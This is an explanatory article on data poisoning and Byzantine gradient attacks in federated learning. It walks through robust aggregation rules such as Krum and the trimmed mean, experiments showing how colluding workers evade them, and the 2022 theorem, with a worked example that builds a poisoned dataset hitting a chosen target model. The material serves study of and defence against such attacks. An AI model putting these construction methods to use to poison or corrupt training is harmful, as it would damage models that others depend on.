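# Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks: When They Are Equivalent and What That Means for Defence

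## Corrupted data and corrupted gradients as two models of attack

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of fitting those numbers to examples. In data poisoning, a contributor supplies corrupted examples, and the training procedure then runs as designed. A Byzantine gradient attack (a gradient attack, for short) can occur when several machines train one model together. Each machine reports how the parameters should change to fit its own data, and a corrupted machine sends a false report. Researchers studied the two threats largely separately until a 2022 theorem showed that, under certain conditions, both can drive a model to the same parameters. The extent of this equivalence determines whether a defence built against one threat also works against the other.

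### How several machines train one model

Training needs a loss function, which scores how badly the model's output misses the right answer on an example. The loss averaged over all the training examples depends only on the parameters, a list of d numbers written θ. The gradient of this average is another list of d numbers, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, computes the gradient again from the new position, and repeats:

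new θ = old θ − γ × (gradient at old θ)

The learning rate γ scales the length of each step. For a single parameter θ with loss (θ − 5)², the gradient is 2(θ − 5). At θ = 1 the gradient is −8, so with γ = 0.1 the parameter moves to 1.8, then to 2.44, and so on towards 5.

A full gradient over millions of examples takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent uses the average gradient of a small random sample, called a mini-batch, at each step. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and quadrupling the mini-batch size halves the noise.

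The work also splits easily across machines. In the standard arrangement, n workers hold data and one server holds the model. In every round the server sends the current θ to the workers, each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages what it receives and takes a step. Federated learning is the version in which the workers are phones, banks or hospitals that never hand over their data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone can at least look for bad data when the whole dataset is visible inside the network, but nobody can in federated learning.

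### The two attackers

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui et al., 2024) compares the two threats. A poisoned worker follows the prescribed algorithm correctly but uses data from a distribution other than the true one, whereas a Byzantine worker may depart from the algorithm in any way.

The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. Training with a trusted server can tolerate a larger share of corrupted participants because each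 worker reports once, to one recipient. The number of corrupted workers, f, must stay below n/2, where n is the total number of workers.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, applied this model of failure to stochastic gradient descent. Their Byzantine workers can send any vectors they like, know how the server combines gradients, see what the honest workers send, and collude. Plain averaging fails against even one such worker. Suppose there are ten workers and the nine honest gradients add up to s. To make the average equal any chosen vector U, the tenth worker sends 10U − s, which brings the total to 10U. The same method works for any weighted sum in which the corrupted worker has a non-zero weight. An attacker who cannot see s cannot set the average exactly, but can still wreck the model by sending one enormous vector.

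Every data-poisoning attack is also a gradient attack. If a poisoner gives worker 7 a corrupted dataset, a Byzantine attacker who controls worker 7 can run the honest gradient code on that same dataset and send the results. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so the model is trained identically. A guarantee that holds against f Byzantine workers therefore also holds against f poisoned ones. The converse is in doubt, because there may not be a dataset that would have the same effect as a given gradient attack.

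Data poisoning is probably the more limited attack, because a gradient attacker can send any list of d numbers, whereas a poisoner can only produce vectors that are the gradient of the loss on some data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its slope with respect to each input is 0 or 1, so no data can produce a slope of 7, but a worker that makes up its gradients can send 7. The poisoner's feasible set (the inputs and labels that the attacker is able or allowed to submit) may restrict the range further, for instance to gradients from genuine images with valid labels.

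The two attacks also differ in timing. A poisoner usually prepares a dataset before training starts and cannot intervene afterwards, while a gradient attacker can choose a new vector at every step in response to the model's current state. Papers also tend to assume that gradient attackers know more. Blanchard and colleagues' Byzantine workers see everything, whereas the poisoner that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic sees neither the model nor its outputs. This difference in knowledge is a convention, since the definition of poisoning allows for a well-informed poisoner, and many gradient attackers in the literature know rather little.

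Less obviously, the two models also differ in what they count as one corruption. The Byzantine model counts corrupted workers, not corrupted examples. If ten workers hold 1,000 examples each and an attacker alters one example on every worker, only a thousandth of the data is bad. But all ten workers then send gradients that depend on bad data, so f = n and no Byzantine guarantee applies. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore treat workers whose whole dataset can be corrupted separately from those with only a fraction exposed. Treating poisoning as a Byzantine attack is safe when the attacker controls whole workers, but it helps little when the poisoned examples are spread thinly across many workers.

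### Combining gradients without trusting all of them

The standard defence replaces the average with a rule that limits the pull of outliers, known as robust aggregation. Four rules recur throughout this subject:

- The mean adds the vectors and divides by n. It has no protection.
- The trimmed mean treats each coordinate separately. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest.
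- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. For single numbers it is the ordinary median.
- Multi-Krum gives each vector a score, the average squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors (itself included), and then averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 1 the rule is Krum.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use this version of Multi-Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning*; the 2017 original counted neighbours slightly differently and picked its m vectors one after another. The score must cover only near neighbours because, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, two colluders could defeat a score that covered distances to all the vectors. One would send a very distant vector, dragging the centre of the whole group away from the honest vectors. The other would send that displaced centre, which would then have the best score.

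Suppose four honest workers report the gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3, and a fifth worker reports a false gradient. Multi-Krum uses m = 4 in this example.

| Rule | Fifth worker sends 98 | Fifth worker sends −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 | 2.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.67 | 2 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum | 3 | 1.25 |

Against the crude lie, the robust rules all stay close to 3, while the mean ends up far from it. The modest lie, a report of −1, is close enough to the cluster that Multi-Krum keeps it and discards the honest 6, which leaves Multi-Krum further from the truth than the plain average. Honest workers send different gradients, partly because of mini-batch noise and partly because of heterogeneity (real differences between their data), and a careful attacker can hide a false report within that variation.

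Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this observation into a definition. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any subset S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (variance of S)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the vectors in S from their own mean. The condition has to hold for every S because the server has no list of who is honest. When the honest workers agree perfectly the variance is zero, and the rule must return their common value. When they differ, the attacker gets some leeway, and κ measures how much. In the example the honest variance is 3.5 and Multi-Krum's squared error under the modest lie is 3.06, a ratio of 0.875. For the mean no finite κ exists, since the lie can grow without limit.

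No rule can reduce κ to zero. Suppose n − f workers report 0 and f workers report 1. If the workers reporting 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero and the rule must output 0. But the workers reporting 1 could equally be honest, with f of the zeros false. The honest mean is then f/(n − f), and the squared error of outputting 0 is f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance. So κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, or one third when one worker in five is corrupt.

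Allouah and colleagues show that the trimmed mean matches this lower bound up to constant factors when few workers are corrupted. Their κ for Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-by-coordinate median does not shrink towards zero as f/n falls. Multi-Krum, which practitioners tend to prefer to Krum, was analysed in this way later. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues had proved a weaker convergence property for it in *AGGREGATHOR* in 2019, and Bareilles and colleagues gave the first bounds on its κ. With one worker in five corrupt and m = n − f, their formulas put the best possible κ between 1.33 and 4.43.

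The definition is useful because it extends from a single round to the whole of training. If G² bounds the variance of honest gradients at every θ, then gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule reaches a model where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that vanishes as the number of steps grows. With homogeneous data and exact gradients, G is zero and the attackers achieve nothing in the long run. This guarantee holds however the false vectors were produced, so it also covers poisoned workers, though it may be stricter than necessary for them.

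### The case that poisoning is the weaker threat

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) tried to break the robust rules in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, and also compared false reports with poisoned data. They simulated 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, in an availability attack, which aims to make the model useless overall. Their workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients, which is equivalent for these rules. The attacker estimated whether an honest round would raise or lower each parameter, then pushed it the opposite way as far as the rule allowed. Against the trimmed mean, the corrupted workers sent values just beyond the honest extremes. Against Krum, the attacker crafted one harmful vector and placed the other 19 right beside it, so that it had close neighbours and therefore a good score.

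The poisoners in the comparison flipped labels, so that their handwritten 3s were labelled as 6s. For a neural network trained on a dataset of handwritten digits with Krum, the error rate was 11% with no attack, 10% under label flipping, and 75% when the attacker manipulated the reports directly, knowing only the data and models on the corrupted workers. With the trimmed mean, the three figures were 6%, 7% and 14%. Label flipping did more harm in other cases. It raised the error rate from 6% to 16% with the median rule on the same digits, and from 17% to 37% with the trimmed mean on images of cancer tissue.

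A second experiment used much more sophisticated poisoned data, made with back-gradient optimisation, which searches for the training examples that most increase the finished model's error. Ten days on one graphics processor produced 240 such examples, to be used alongside 6,000 honest ones. In ordinary centralised training, they raised a simple classifier's error from 10% to 16%. Fang and colleagues then spread the poisoned examples over the 20 corrupted workers.

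| Rule | No attack | 240 poisoned examples | Direct manipulation, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 15% | 54% |
| Krum | 23% | 25% | 85% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 27% |
| Median | 13% | 14% | 19% |

These gaps are large, but the comparison favoured the gradient attack. The poison amounted to about a dozen examples per corrupted worker, compared with about 60 honest examples on each worker. It was designed against a centralised learner, without accounting for Krum or the trimmed mean, and it stayed fixed while the gradient attack was recomputed every round. The experiment shows that the best poisons of 2019 were weak against robust aggregation, but it does not rule out a more effective poisoned dataset.

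Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, continued the argument on practical grounds. Research on gradient attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled 20% or more of the workers. For an app like Google's Gboard keyboard, with around a billion installations, a quarter of the workers would be 250 million phones. To send arbitrary vectors, the attacker must break into each device, keep control of it, and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Corrupting the data on a device takes far less access. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore estimated that an attacker could plausibly corrupt up to 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for manipulated updates.

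Within those limits, even the plain average remained reasonably accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split among 1,000 simulated devices, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under data poisoning and to 82.9% under manipulated updates. On a dataset of shopping records, accuracy was 85.4% without an attack, 85.3% under data poisoning and 76.4% under manipulated updates. Robust rules kept the loss to about one percentage point or less. So did scaling down any update above a fixed length, which takes much less computation. Capping how much data each device may contribute was effective on its own against data poisoning.

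Shejwalkar and colleagues go too far in presenting their results for the average as contradicting the claim that one Byzantine worker can stop it from converging. They explain the results by noting that the server samples only a few devices per round. In their largest simulation it picked 50 out of 34,000, so at a corruption rate of 0.01% a bad device turned up in roughly one round in 200. They agree that when one does, a single update is enough to ruin the model. They also measured damage by the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so a model destroyed in a late round is still scored on its earlier peak. The study doesn't refute Blanchard and colleagues' algebra, but it does establish that arbitrary vectors are hard for an attacker to send, and that someone running a large federated system might reasonably worry about poisoned data first.

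By 2021, then, there was a respectable case that the Byzantine model was overkill: poisoning was the realistic threat, it looked much weaker, and robust aggregation charged for protection against something stronger. Both halves of that case rest on the attacks people had managed to build. Asking whether poisoning is weaker in principle turns out to involve four different questions:

- Can both attacks reach the same models? This is a matter of existence: for a given gradient attack, is there some dataset that leads training to the same parameters? The 2022 theorem belongs here.
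- Do they force the same optimisation error? The concern here is the worst case over all attacks, measured by how far the trained model's loss on the honest workers' training objective is from the best achievable. Two attacks can share a worst case without being able to imitate each other move for move.
- Do they do the same damage to neural networks? Proofs in this field often assume loss functions much better behaved than a neural network's, and a poison that exists on paper may be impossible to find or to fit inside the feasible set.
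- Do they harm performance on unseen data equally? A model can fit the honest training data as well under one attack as under the other and still do worse on examples it has never met.

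## The 2022 theorem that turns a gradient attack into a dataset

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for one family of training systems, a single poisoner can steer the system to any model that a single gradient attacker can, as long as the false gradients eventually converge. Under that condition, poisoning is no weaker a threat than a gradient attack, although earlier experiments suggested it was.

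The theorem covers personalised federated learning with convex loss functions. A function is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Any point where the gradient of such a function is zero is a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

### Local models and the global model

Ordinary federated learning produces one set of parameters for everybody. Personalised federated learning gives each user a local model, as a phone keyboard might learn one person's turns of phrase, and ties the local models loosely to a shared global model. Users with little data can then borrow from the rest. Write θᵢ for the local model of user i, Dᵢ for that user's dataset and ρ for the global model. With n users, training looks for the models that minimise

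Loss = L₁(θ₁, D₁) + … + Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + R(ρ, θ₁) + … + R(ρ, θₙ)

Each L term measures how badly a local model fits its owner's data. Each R term, the regulariser, is a penalty that grows as a local model moves away from the global one. Dinh, Tran and Nguyen (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Moreau Envelopes*, tied local models to a global model with a squared distance. Farhadkhani and colleagues generalise this and consider three regularisers, in which λ sets the strength of the tie and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length:

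| Regulariser | R(ρ, θ) | Gradient with respect to ρ | Plausible gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared ℓ2 | λ‖ρ − θ‖² | 2λ(ρ − θ) | Any vector |
| ℓ2 | λ‖ρ − θ‖ | λ(ρ − θ)/‖ρ − θ‖ | Any vector of length at most λ |
| Smooth ℓ2 | λ√(1 + ‖ρ − θ‖²) | λ(ρ − θ)/√(1 + ‖ρ − θ‖²) | Any vector of length at most λ |

As λ grows without limit, the local models merge with the global one and ordinary federated learning returns.

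If users hand over their data, one machine can minimise the whole loss, and a dishonest user can do nothing except supply bad data. The federated version runs in the usual rounds, except that user i first refits θᵢ to the current ρ and then reports gᵢ, the gradient of R(ρ, θᵢ) with respect to ρ. The server adds up the reports instead of averaging them:

new ρ = old ρ − γ × (g₁ + … + gₙ)

The gradient of the data loss never leaves the user's device. A user's data therefore affects the global model only through that user's local model, and the whole proof depends on this.

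It also means that a server can detect some false reports. An honest report always equals the gradient of R(ρ, θ) for some θ, so the server can reject any vector that no θ could produce. The last column of the table lists the vectors that pass this check, which Farhadkhani and colleagues call plausible. Under squared ℓ2 the check rejects nothing, because any vector g is what an honest user with the local model ρ − g/(2λ) would send. The other two regularisers cap the length of a plausible vector at λ. With plain ℓ2, an honest report has length exactly λ unless θ and ρ coincide. There the distance function has a sharp corner, and every shorter vector also counts as a gradient. Smooth ℓ2 rounds off the corner, and its gradients can get arbitrarily close to length λ without reaching it. The definition of the plausible set includes such limiting vectors.

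The choice of regulariser determines which of two aggregation rules from the previous section applies. For given local models, squared ℓ2 puts the global model at their mean, and ℓ2 puts it at their geometric median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) describes the geometric median in terms of forces. Every participant pulls the point towards their preferred position with one unit of force, however far away that position is, and the point comes to rest where the forces cancel. Under squared ℓ2 the force grows with distance, so a participant who claims an extreme position pulls harder.

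### A guarantee to honest users

The theorem also needs the system to learn well from honest people. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that each honest user has a preferred model θ†, the one that user would like the system to learn. An honest dataset is consistent with that model. The user might, for example, draw random queries and label them with the answers θ† gives, perhaps with some noise. A learning algorithm is then locally PAC* if it has this property:

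Suppose we choose any group of users, any preferred model for each of them, and any fixed datasets for everybody else. Then for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number k such that if each user in the group supplies at least k honest data points, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them receives a local model within distance ε of the one they prefer.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for describing what an algorithm can learn from random examples. The δ corresponds to "probably" and the ε to "approximately". Farhadkhani and colleagues add the asterisk because they leave out the usual requirements on how fast learning must be.

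They argue that a system ought to have this property, since otherwise a person could contribute honest data for years without ever getting the model they want. But the definition allows any preferred model, so an attacker who picks a harmful model and labels data consistently with it counts as an honest user. The guarantee then applies to the attacker, who can make their own local model whatever they like, given enough data. It gives honest users little protection, because the number of examples they need, k, depends on everyone else's datasets and may rise when an attacker joins.

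### What the theorem states

Suppose that the learning algorithm is locally PAC*, that R is one of the three regularisers, that every user's loss is convex, and that the learning rate γ is constant. Fix the datasets of all users except one, the attacker s, and choose any target model τ. Theorem 1 states that the following two conditions are equivalent:

- There is a converging gradient attack by s under which the global model converges to τ.
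- For every ε > 0 there is a dataset for s such that the global model minimising the loss lies within distance ε of τ.

The theorem covers only gradient attacks that converge, meaning that the vectors s sends approach a limit. The attacker may react to every round of training, but it cannot keep switching between different vectors forever. The attack must also be plausible, which makes it weaker than the previous section's unrestricted Byzantine attack except under squared ℓ2.

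The theorem shows that a gradient attacker and a data poisoner can reach the same targets, up to ε, but it does not guarantee that they can reach any particular target. If a regulariser keeps a gradient attacker away from τ, it also keeps a poisoner away from τ.

The proof uses a third attack, the model attack, in which s picks a fixed model φ and reports gradients as though φ were its local model, regardless of its data. Lemma 3, "Reduction from model attack to gradient attack", constructs a model attack from a gradient attack. Lemma 2, "Reduction from data poisoning to model attack", then constructs a dataset from that model attack. The titles are easy to misread because each names the starting attack last.

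### From the gradient attack to a fixed model

Let g be the limit of the attacker's vectors, and suppose the global model converges to τ. With a constant learning rate, the model can converge only if the reports add up to zero, so the honest reports at τ must add up to −g.

The attacker now looks for a fixed model φ that would produce the report g when the global model is at τ. Under squared ℓ2 this means solving 2λ(τ − φ) = g, which gives

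φ = τ − g/(2λ)

If s behaves as though its local model were φ, the reports again add up to zero at τ.

The theorem concerns the minimum of the loss, so balance at τ is not enough by itself. A function can also have zero gradient at a maximum or at a local minimum that is not global, but convexity rules this out. Let H(ρ) be the lowest total that the honest users' terms can reach when the global model is ρ. Its gradient is the sum of the honest reports. Minimising a convex function over some of its variables leaves a convex function of the others, so H is convex. Training under the model attack minimises H(ρ) + R(ρ, φ), which is also convex. This sum has zero gradient at τ, so τ is its minimum.

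The capped regularisers need one more step. Under smooth ℓ2, the attacker may have sent vectors whose limit has length exactly λ, which no φ can produce. But some φ comes as close as required, because every vector in the plausible set is either produced by a real model or a limit of such vectors. With this φ, the gradient of the loss at τ is small but not zero. The proof then uses strong convexity to show that the minimum is near τ. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least some μ > 0 in the region concerned, so the gradient at distance r from the minimum has length at least μr. If φ makes the length of the gradient at τ at most με/2, the minimum lies within ε of τ.

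Theorem 1 also lists plain ℓ2, but the written proof of this step relies on curvature that plain ℓ2 doesn't have, so the proof strictly covers only the squared and smooth versions.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also show that the global model's convergence need not be assumed separately. Suppose the honest losses are smooth (their gradients change at a limited rate), honest users refit their local models fully in each round, and the regulariser is squared or smooth ℓ2. Then the global model converges if the attacker's vectors converge and γ is small enough. Once the vectors are close to g, the server is in effect running gradient descent on H(ρ) + g·ρ, which has a single minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to that minimum by a factor below one and adds an error that shrinks to zero as the vectors approach g.

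The final model depends only on the limit g, so a dataset prepared in advance can match an attacker who reacts to every round. The attacker's earlier vectors affect only the path training takes to reach that model.

### From the fixed model to a dataset

The attacker next needs data that will make the system learn φ. They generate it the same way as honest data, by drawing random queries and answering them with φ. By local PAC* learning, enough of these examples bring the attacker's learned local model as close to φ as required.

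The remaining step is to show that a small error in the attacker's local model causes only a small error in the global model. In the exact model attack, the attacker's model is φ and the loss has a unique minimum. Because the minimum is unique and the loss grows without bound at great distances, there is some fixed h > 0 such that any outcome with the global model, or some honest user's local model, at least ε from its position at that minimum has a loss at least h above the minimum.

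In the data attack, the model the system learns from the attacker's data takes the place of φ. The regulariser is continuous, so if the learned model is close enough to φ, the cost of any outcome that could compete with the original minimum changes by at most h/3. The original minimum now costs at most h/3 more than before, while every distant alternative costs at least 2h/3 more than the old minimum did. The new minimum therefore lies within ε of the old one. Honest users' local models also end up within ε of where the model attack would have put them, so the dataset reproduces the attack's side effects too.

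The attacker's examples are random, and local PAC* learning gives only a probability of success. This is enough because the theorem requires only that a working dataset exist, and one must exist if a random dataset works with probability at least one half.

### From the dataset back to a gradient attack

As the previous section showed, a gradient attacker can always copy a poisoner. The paper's proof again uses a model attack as an intermediate step, with φ set to the local model that the system learns for s from the poisoned dataset. The loss then lacks only the term for the attacker's data. That term is constant once φ is fixed, so removing it doesn't change where the minimum is. This is the paper's Lemma 1, "Reduction from model attack to data poisoning".

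A model attack becomes a gradient attack when s runs the honest reporting code on φ, with a small constant learning rate so that training converges.

The poisoner's datasets only need to bring the global model near τ, whereas the gradient attack has to converge to τ itself. The paper doesn't spell out this last step, but it follows from the paper's definitions, at least for the squared and smooth regularisers. For a sequence of datasets that bring the global model ever closer to τ, some plausible vector balances the honest reports at each resulting model. Because the honest reports vary continuously with the global model and the set of plausible vectors includes its own limits, a plausible vector also balances the honest reports at τ. The attacker can send that same vector in every round.

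*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, a later paper by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), concluded that, at least in this setting, both the vulnerability to poisoning and the defences against it "can be completely understood by the (easier) study of gradient attacks". The theorem supports this for vulnerability, but the claim is too broad for defences. The server in Theorem 1 adds up the plausible reports, and the only defence is the regulariser, so the theorem does not directly cover a server that uses Krum or a trimmed mean.

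### Why linear and logistic regression qualify

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that two standard methods satisfy local PAC* learning, so the theorem that assumes this property applies to real methods. In both, the local loss is a sum over the user's examples plus a small penalty ν‖θ‖², which discourages large parameters. If the loss used an average instead of a sum, more examples would not increase the weight of the user's data relative to the penalty, and the penalty would keep pulling the local model away from θ† however much data arrived.

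The proof uses a stronger property called gradient-PAC*. Let r be the distance between a candidate model θ and the preferred model θ†. With k honest examples, the property requires that

(θ − θ†)·∇L(θ) ≥ A × k × min(r, r²) − B × k^α × r

for every θ at once, with a probability that tends to 1 as k grows. Here ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the user's local loss. The constants A and B are positive and α is below 1. All three may depend on an upper limit on the length of θ†, but not on k.

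The left-hand side is positive when the gradient points away from θ†, so that gradient descent moves towards θ†. The first term on the right is the pull of the data towards θ†, which grows in proportion to k. The second is an allowance for noise, which grows more slowly. With enough data, the first term exceeds the second everywhere except very close to θ†.

To get from there to local PAC* learning, the regulariser has to lose as well. Under squared ℓ2 its pull could in principle be enormous, so the proof first shows that, with enough data, the learned local model stays within distance 2 of θ†. Anything farther away would fit the data so badly that the total loss would exceed that of a simple alternative. This keeps the global model within a bounded region too, and the regulariser's pull on the local model then has some maximum E that doesn't grow with k. At the minimum, the pull of the data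 can't exceed the noise and the regulariser combined. For large k this gives

r ≤ (B × k^α + E)/(A × k)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so the user gets the preferred model in the end.

Linear regression predicts the answer to a query q, a list of numbers, as the dot product q·θ. Honest answers equal q·θ† plus random noise that averages zero, and the loss on an example with answer a is ½(q·θ − a)². Leaving aside the weight penalty, the left-hand side of the gradient-PAC* condition works out as

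the sum of (q·(θ − θ†))² − (θ − θ†)·(the sum of noise × q)

Both sums run over the user's examples. The first is a sum of squares and grows in proportion to k × r², provided the queries vary in every direction. If the third number in every query were zero, no amount of data would reveal the third parameter. To guarantee variation in every direction, Theorem 2 requires the average of the matrix qqᵀ to be positive definite. In the second sum, positive and negative noise largely cancel, and the proof shows that with high probability the sum's length stays below a constant times k^(3/4). Linear regression satisfies the condition with α = 3/4.

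Logistic regression handles questions with two possible labels. The model gives the first label a probability of σ(q·θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Honest users choose labels at random with the probabilities that θ† assigns. This randomness carries information, because the mixture of labels near the boundary between the two classes shows how sharply the preferred model separates them. In place of the sum of squares there is now a sum of terms

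(q·θ − q·θ†) × (σ(q·θ) − σ(q·θ†))

No term is negative, since σ always increases. When θ is near θ†, both factors shrink with the distance, so the product behaves like r². Far away, the second factor can't exceed 1, so the product grows only in proportion to r. This is why the condition contains min(r, r²). The hard part of the proof is showing that the bound holds in every direction at once. The proof does this by checking a finite set of directions, chosen so that every other direction is close to one of them. Theorem 3 requires bounded queries that span the whole space, and again α = 3/4.

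Deep neural networks generally fail the condition. Swapping two neurons changes the list of parameters without changing what the network computes, so honest data can't determine one preferred list. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, accordingly describe the equivalence as proven in convex settings. They also point out that attacking only a network's last layer amounts to attacking a logistic regression.

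### An example with one parameter

Suppose each model is a single number, λ = 1, and ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0 whatever happens. An eleventh user wants to move the global model to 1.

Under squared ℓ2, an honest user whose local model is 0 reports a gradient of 2ρ. At the target of ρ = 1, the ten honest users' gradients add up to 20, so the attacker has to contribute −20. If the attacker sends −20 in every round, the total is 20ρ − 20, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the global model moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and onwards towards 1.

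The formula for the model attack gives φ = 1 − (−20)/2 = 11. We can check this by minimising the global model's loss, which is now 10ρ² + (ρ − 11)². Its derivative, 20ρ + 2(ρ − 11) = 22ρ − 22, is zero at ρ = 1. This is also the mean of ten zeros and an 11.

The dataset example uses linear regression without the weight penalty. The general method is to label queries with the answers φ would give. If the attacker supplies k copies of the query 1 with the answer 11, the global model ends up at 11k/(11k + 20). This is 0.35 for one copy, 0.85 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. The global model approaches the target but never reaches it, because the regulariser keeps the attacker's local model slightly below 11.

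In linear regression, though, the attacker can compensate for that drag and hit the target exactly with a single data point. Theorem 5 in the paper proves that such a point exists for any target under squared ℓ2. Here it is the query 20 with the answer 221. The model 11 would answer 220, and the extra 1 offsets the regulariser. With the attacker's local model written as θ, the loss is now

10ρ² + (ρ − θ)² + ½(20θ − 221)²

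The derivative with respect to ρ is 20ρ + 2(ρ − θ), which at ρ = 1 and θ = 11 is 20 − 20 = 0. The derivative with respect to θ is 2(θ − ρ) + 20(20θ − 221), which at the same point is 20 − 20 = 0. The loss is strictly convex, so this is its only minimum, and one data point therefore has the same effect as the whole gradient attack.

With more parameters, the query is the sum of the honest gradients at the target, and the answer is the one φ would give, plus 1. The paper's appendix has minus 1, which is a sign error. In this example, that error would change the answer to 219 and leave the global model at about 0.991.

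With plain ℓ2, by contrast, the global model stays at 0. The ten honest users each pull it towards 0 with a force of 1, and the eleventh can pull the other way with a force of at most 1, so the server would reject a report of −20 as implausible. A fixed model of 11, or of 11 million, pulls no harder than a fixed model of 1, and no dataset can pull harder either.

Smooth ℓ2 lets the attacker move the global model slightly away from 0, because the honest users' pull weakens as the model gets close to 0. If the attacker reports −1 in every round, the global model settles where 10ρ/√(1 + ρ²) = 1, at ρ = 1/√99, or about 0.1005. No dataset can move it that far, since the attacker's local model would have to be infinitely large, but a dataset that produces a large enough local model can bring the global model arbitrarily close to that point.

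## What the reduction assumes and how much data it costs

Belgoumri and colleagues summarise the 2022 theorem as an algorithm that builds an equivalent poisoned dataset from any attack on the gradients, but they leave out its conditions. The proof needs convex losses that sum over each user's examples, and false gradients that converge. The attacker must be able to supply any number of examples and choose their inputs and labels freely. The proof also takes everyone else's data as given, so in practice the attacker has to know or guess what the honest users contribute. Some of these conditions are essential, but an attacker on linear regression can do without others.

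### Convexity and convergence

Without convexity, a gradient attacker can reach models that no poisoner can. Suppose the global model is a single number ρ, the regulariser is squared ℓ2 with λ = 1, and the honest users' terms add up to (ρ² − 1)² in the region that matters. This sum has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. A gradient attacker who wants the model at 0 can hold it there by cancelling the honest reports in every round and adding a small push towards 0. The false vectors shrink to zero as the model approaches 0, so the attack converges.

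A poisoner can act only through a local model φ, which adds (ρ − φ)² to the curve. The total then has curvature 12ρ² − 2, which is negative for ρ between −0.4 and 0.4. There is therefore no minimum in that region for any φ, so no dataset can put the model there. This cannot happen with convex losses, because their curvature is never negative.

Convergence matters because a poisoned dataset produces one minimum, where training settles, whereas a gradient attacker can keep the model moving indefinitely. Suppose ten honest users' local models stay at 0, as in the previous section's example, with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. If an eleventh user alternates between reporting gradients of 1,800 and −1,800, the global model eventually jumps between −10 and 10.

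The constant learning rate also matters. If the rate fell to zero quickly enough, the model could stop changing before the reports cancelled out, and the attacker's final vector would no longer identify a suitable φ.

### Capping or averaging each user's data

Local PAC* learning guarantees that users get their preferred model if they supply enough data, so capping each user's data breaks the guarantee. For example, in a regression with one parameter, suppose a user supplies k examples, all with the query 1 and the answer that their preferred model would give. Under squared ℓ2 regularization with λ = 1, the distance between the user's local model and their preferred model is 2/(k + 2) of the distance between the global model and the preferred model. With a cap of 18 examples, at least a tenth of that distance always remains.

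The cap hardly affects users whose preferences are close to the global model, while those with unusual preferences, who benefit most from personalisation, lose the most. If an attacker has moved the global model, the cap also leaves honest users more exposed to its influence, since they can't outweigh it with their own data.

In return, the cap can limit an attacker's effect on the global model. At the minimum, the pull of the attacker's data on the attacker's local model exactly balances the pull of the regulariser, which pulls the global model just as hard in the opposite direction. So, leaving aside the small weight penalty, the attacker's pull on the global model equals the combined pull of the poisoned examples. In logistic regression, one example's gradient is never longer than its query. If the system accepts at most k examples per user and no query longer than M, no user's pull can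 exceed k × M.

Farhadkhani and colleagues cite earlier positive results for settings where each user supplies only one data point. But any limit per user depends on stopping people from opening extra accounts, and they also cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Averaging the loss over a user's examples instead of summing it has a similar effect to a very tight cap. In the one-parameter regression, k identical examples have the same average loss as one, so two-thirds of the gap remains however much data the user supplies. Averaging also limits a poisoner who labels ordinary queries with φ. In the previous section's example, the global model would stay at 0.35 instead of approaching 1.

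This condition is awkward because the personalised systems that the theorem generalises use averages, as Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix, they argue for sums, partly on the ground that a user with more data is more reliable, and report an experiment with honest users only. Ten "idle" users had 10 images each from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and one "active" user had all 60,000. The experimenters randomised 60% of the labels to make the task harder.

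| Model and loss | Idle users' accuracy | Active user's accuracy | Global model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| Linear, summed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Two-layer network, averaged | 55% | 56% | 58% |
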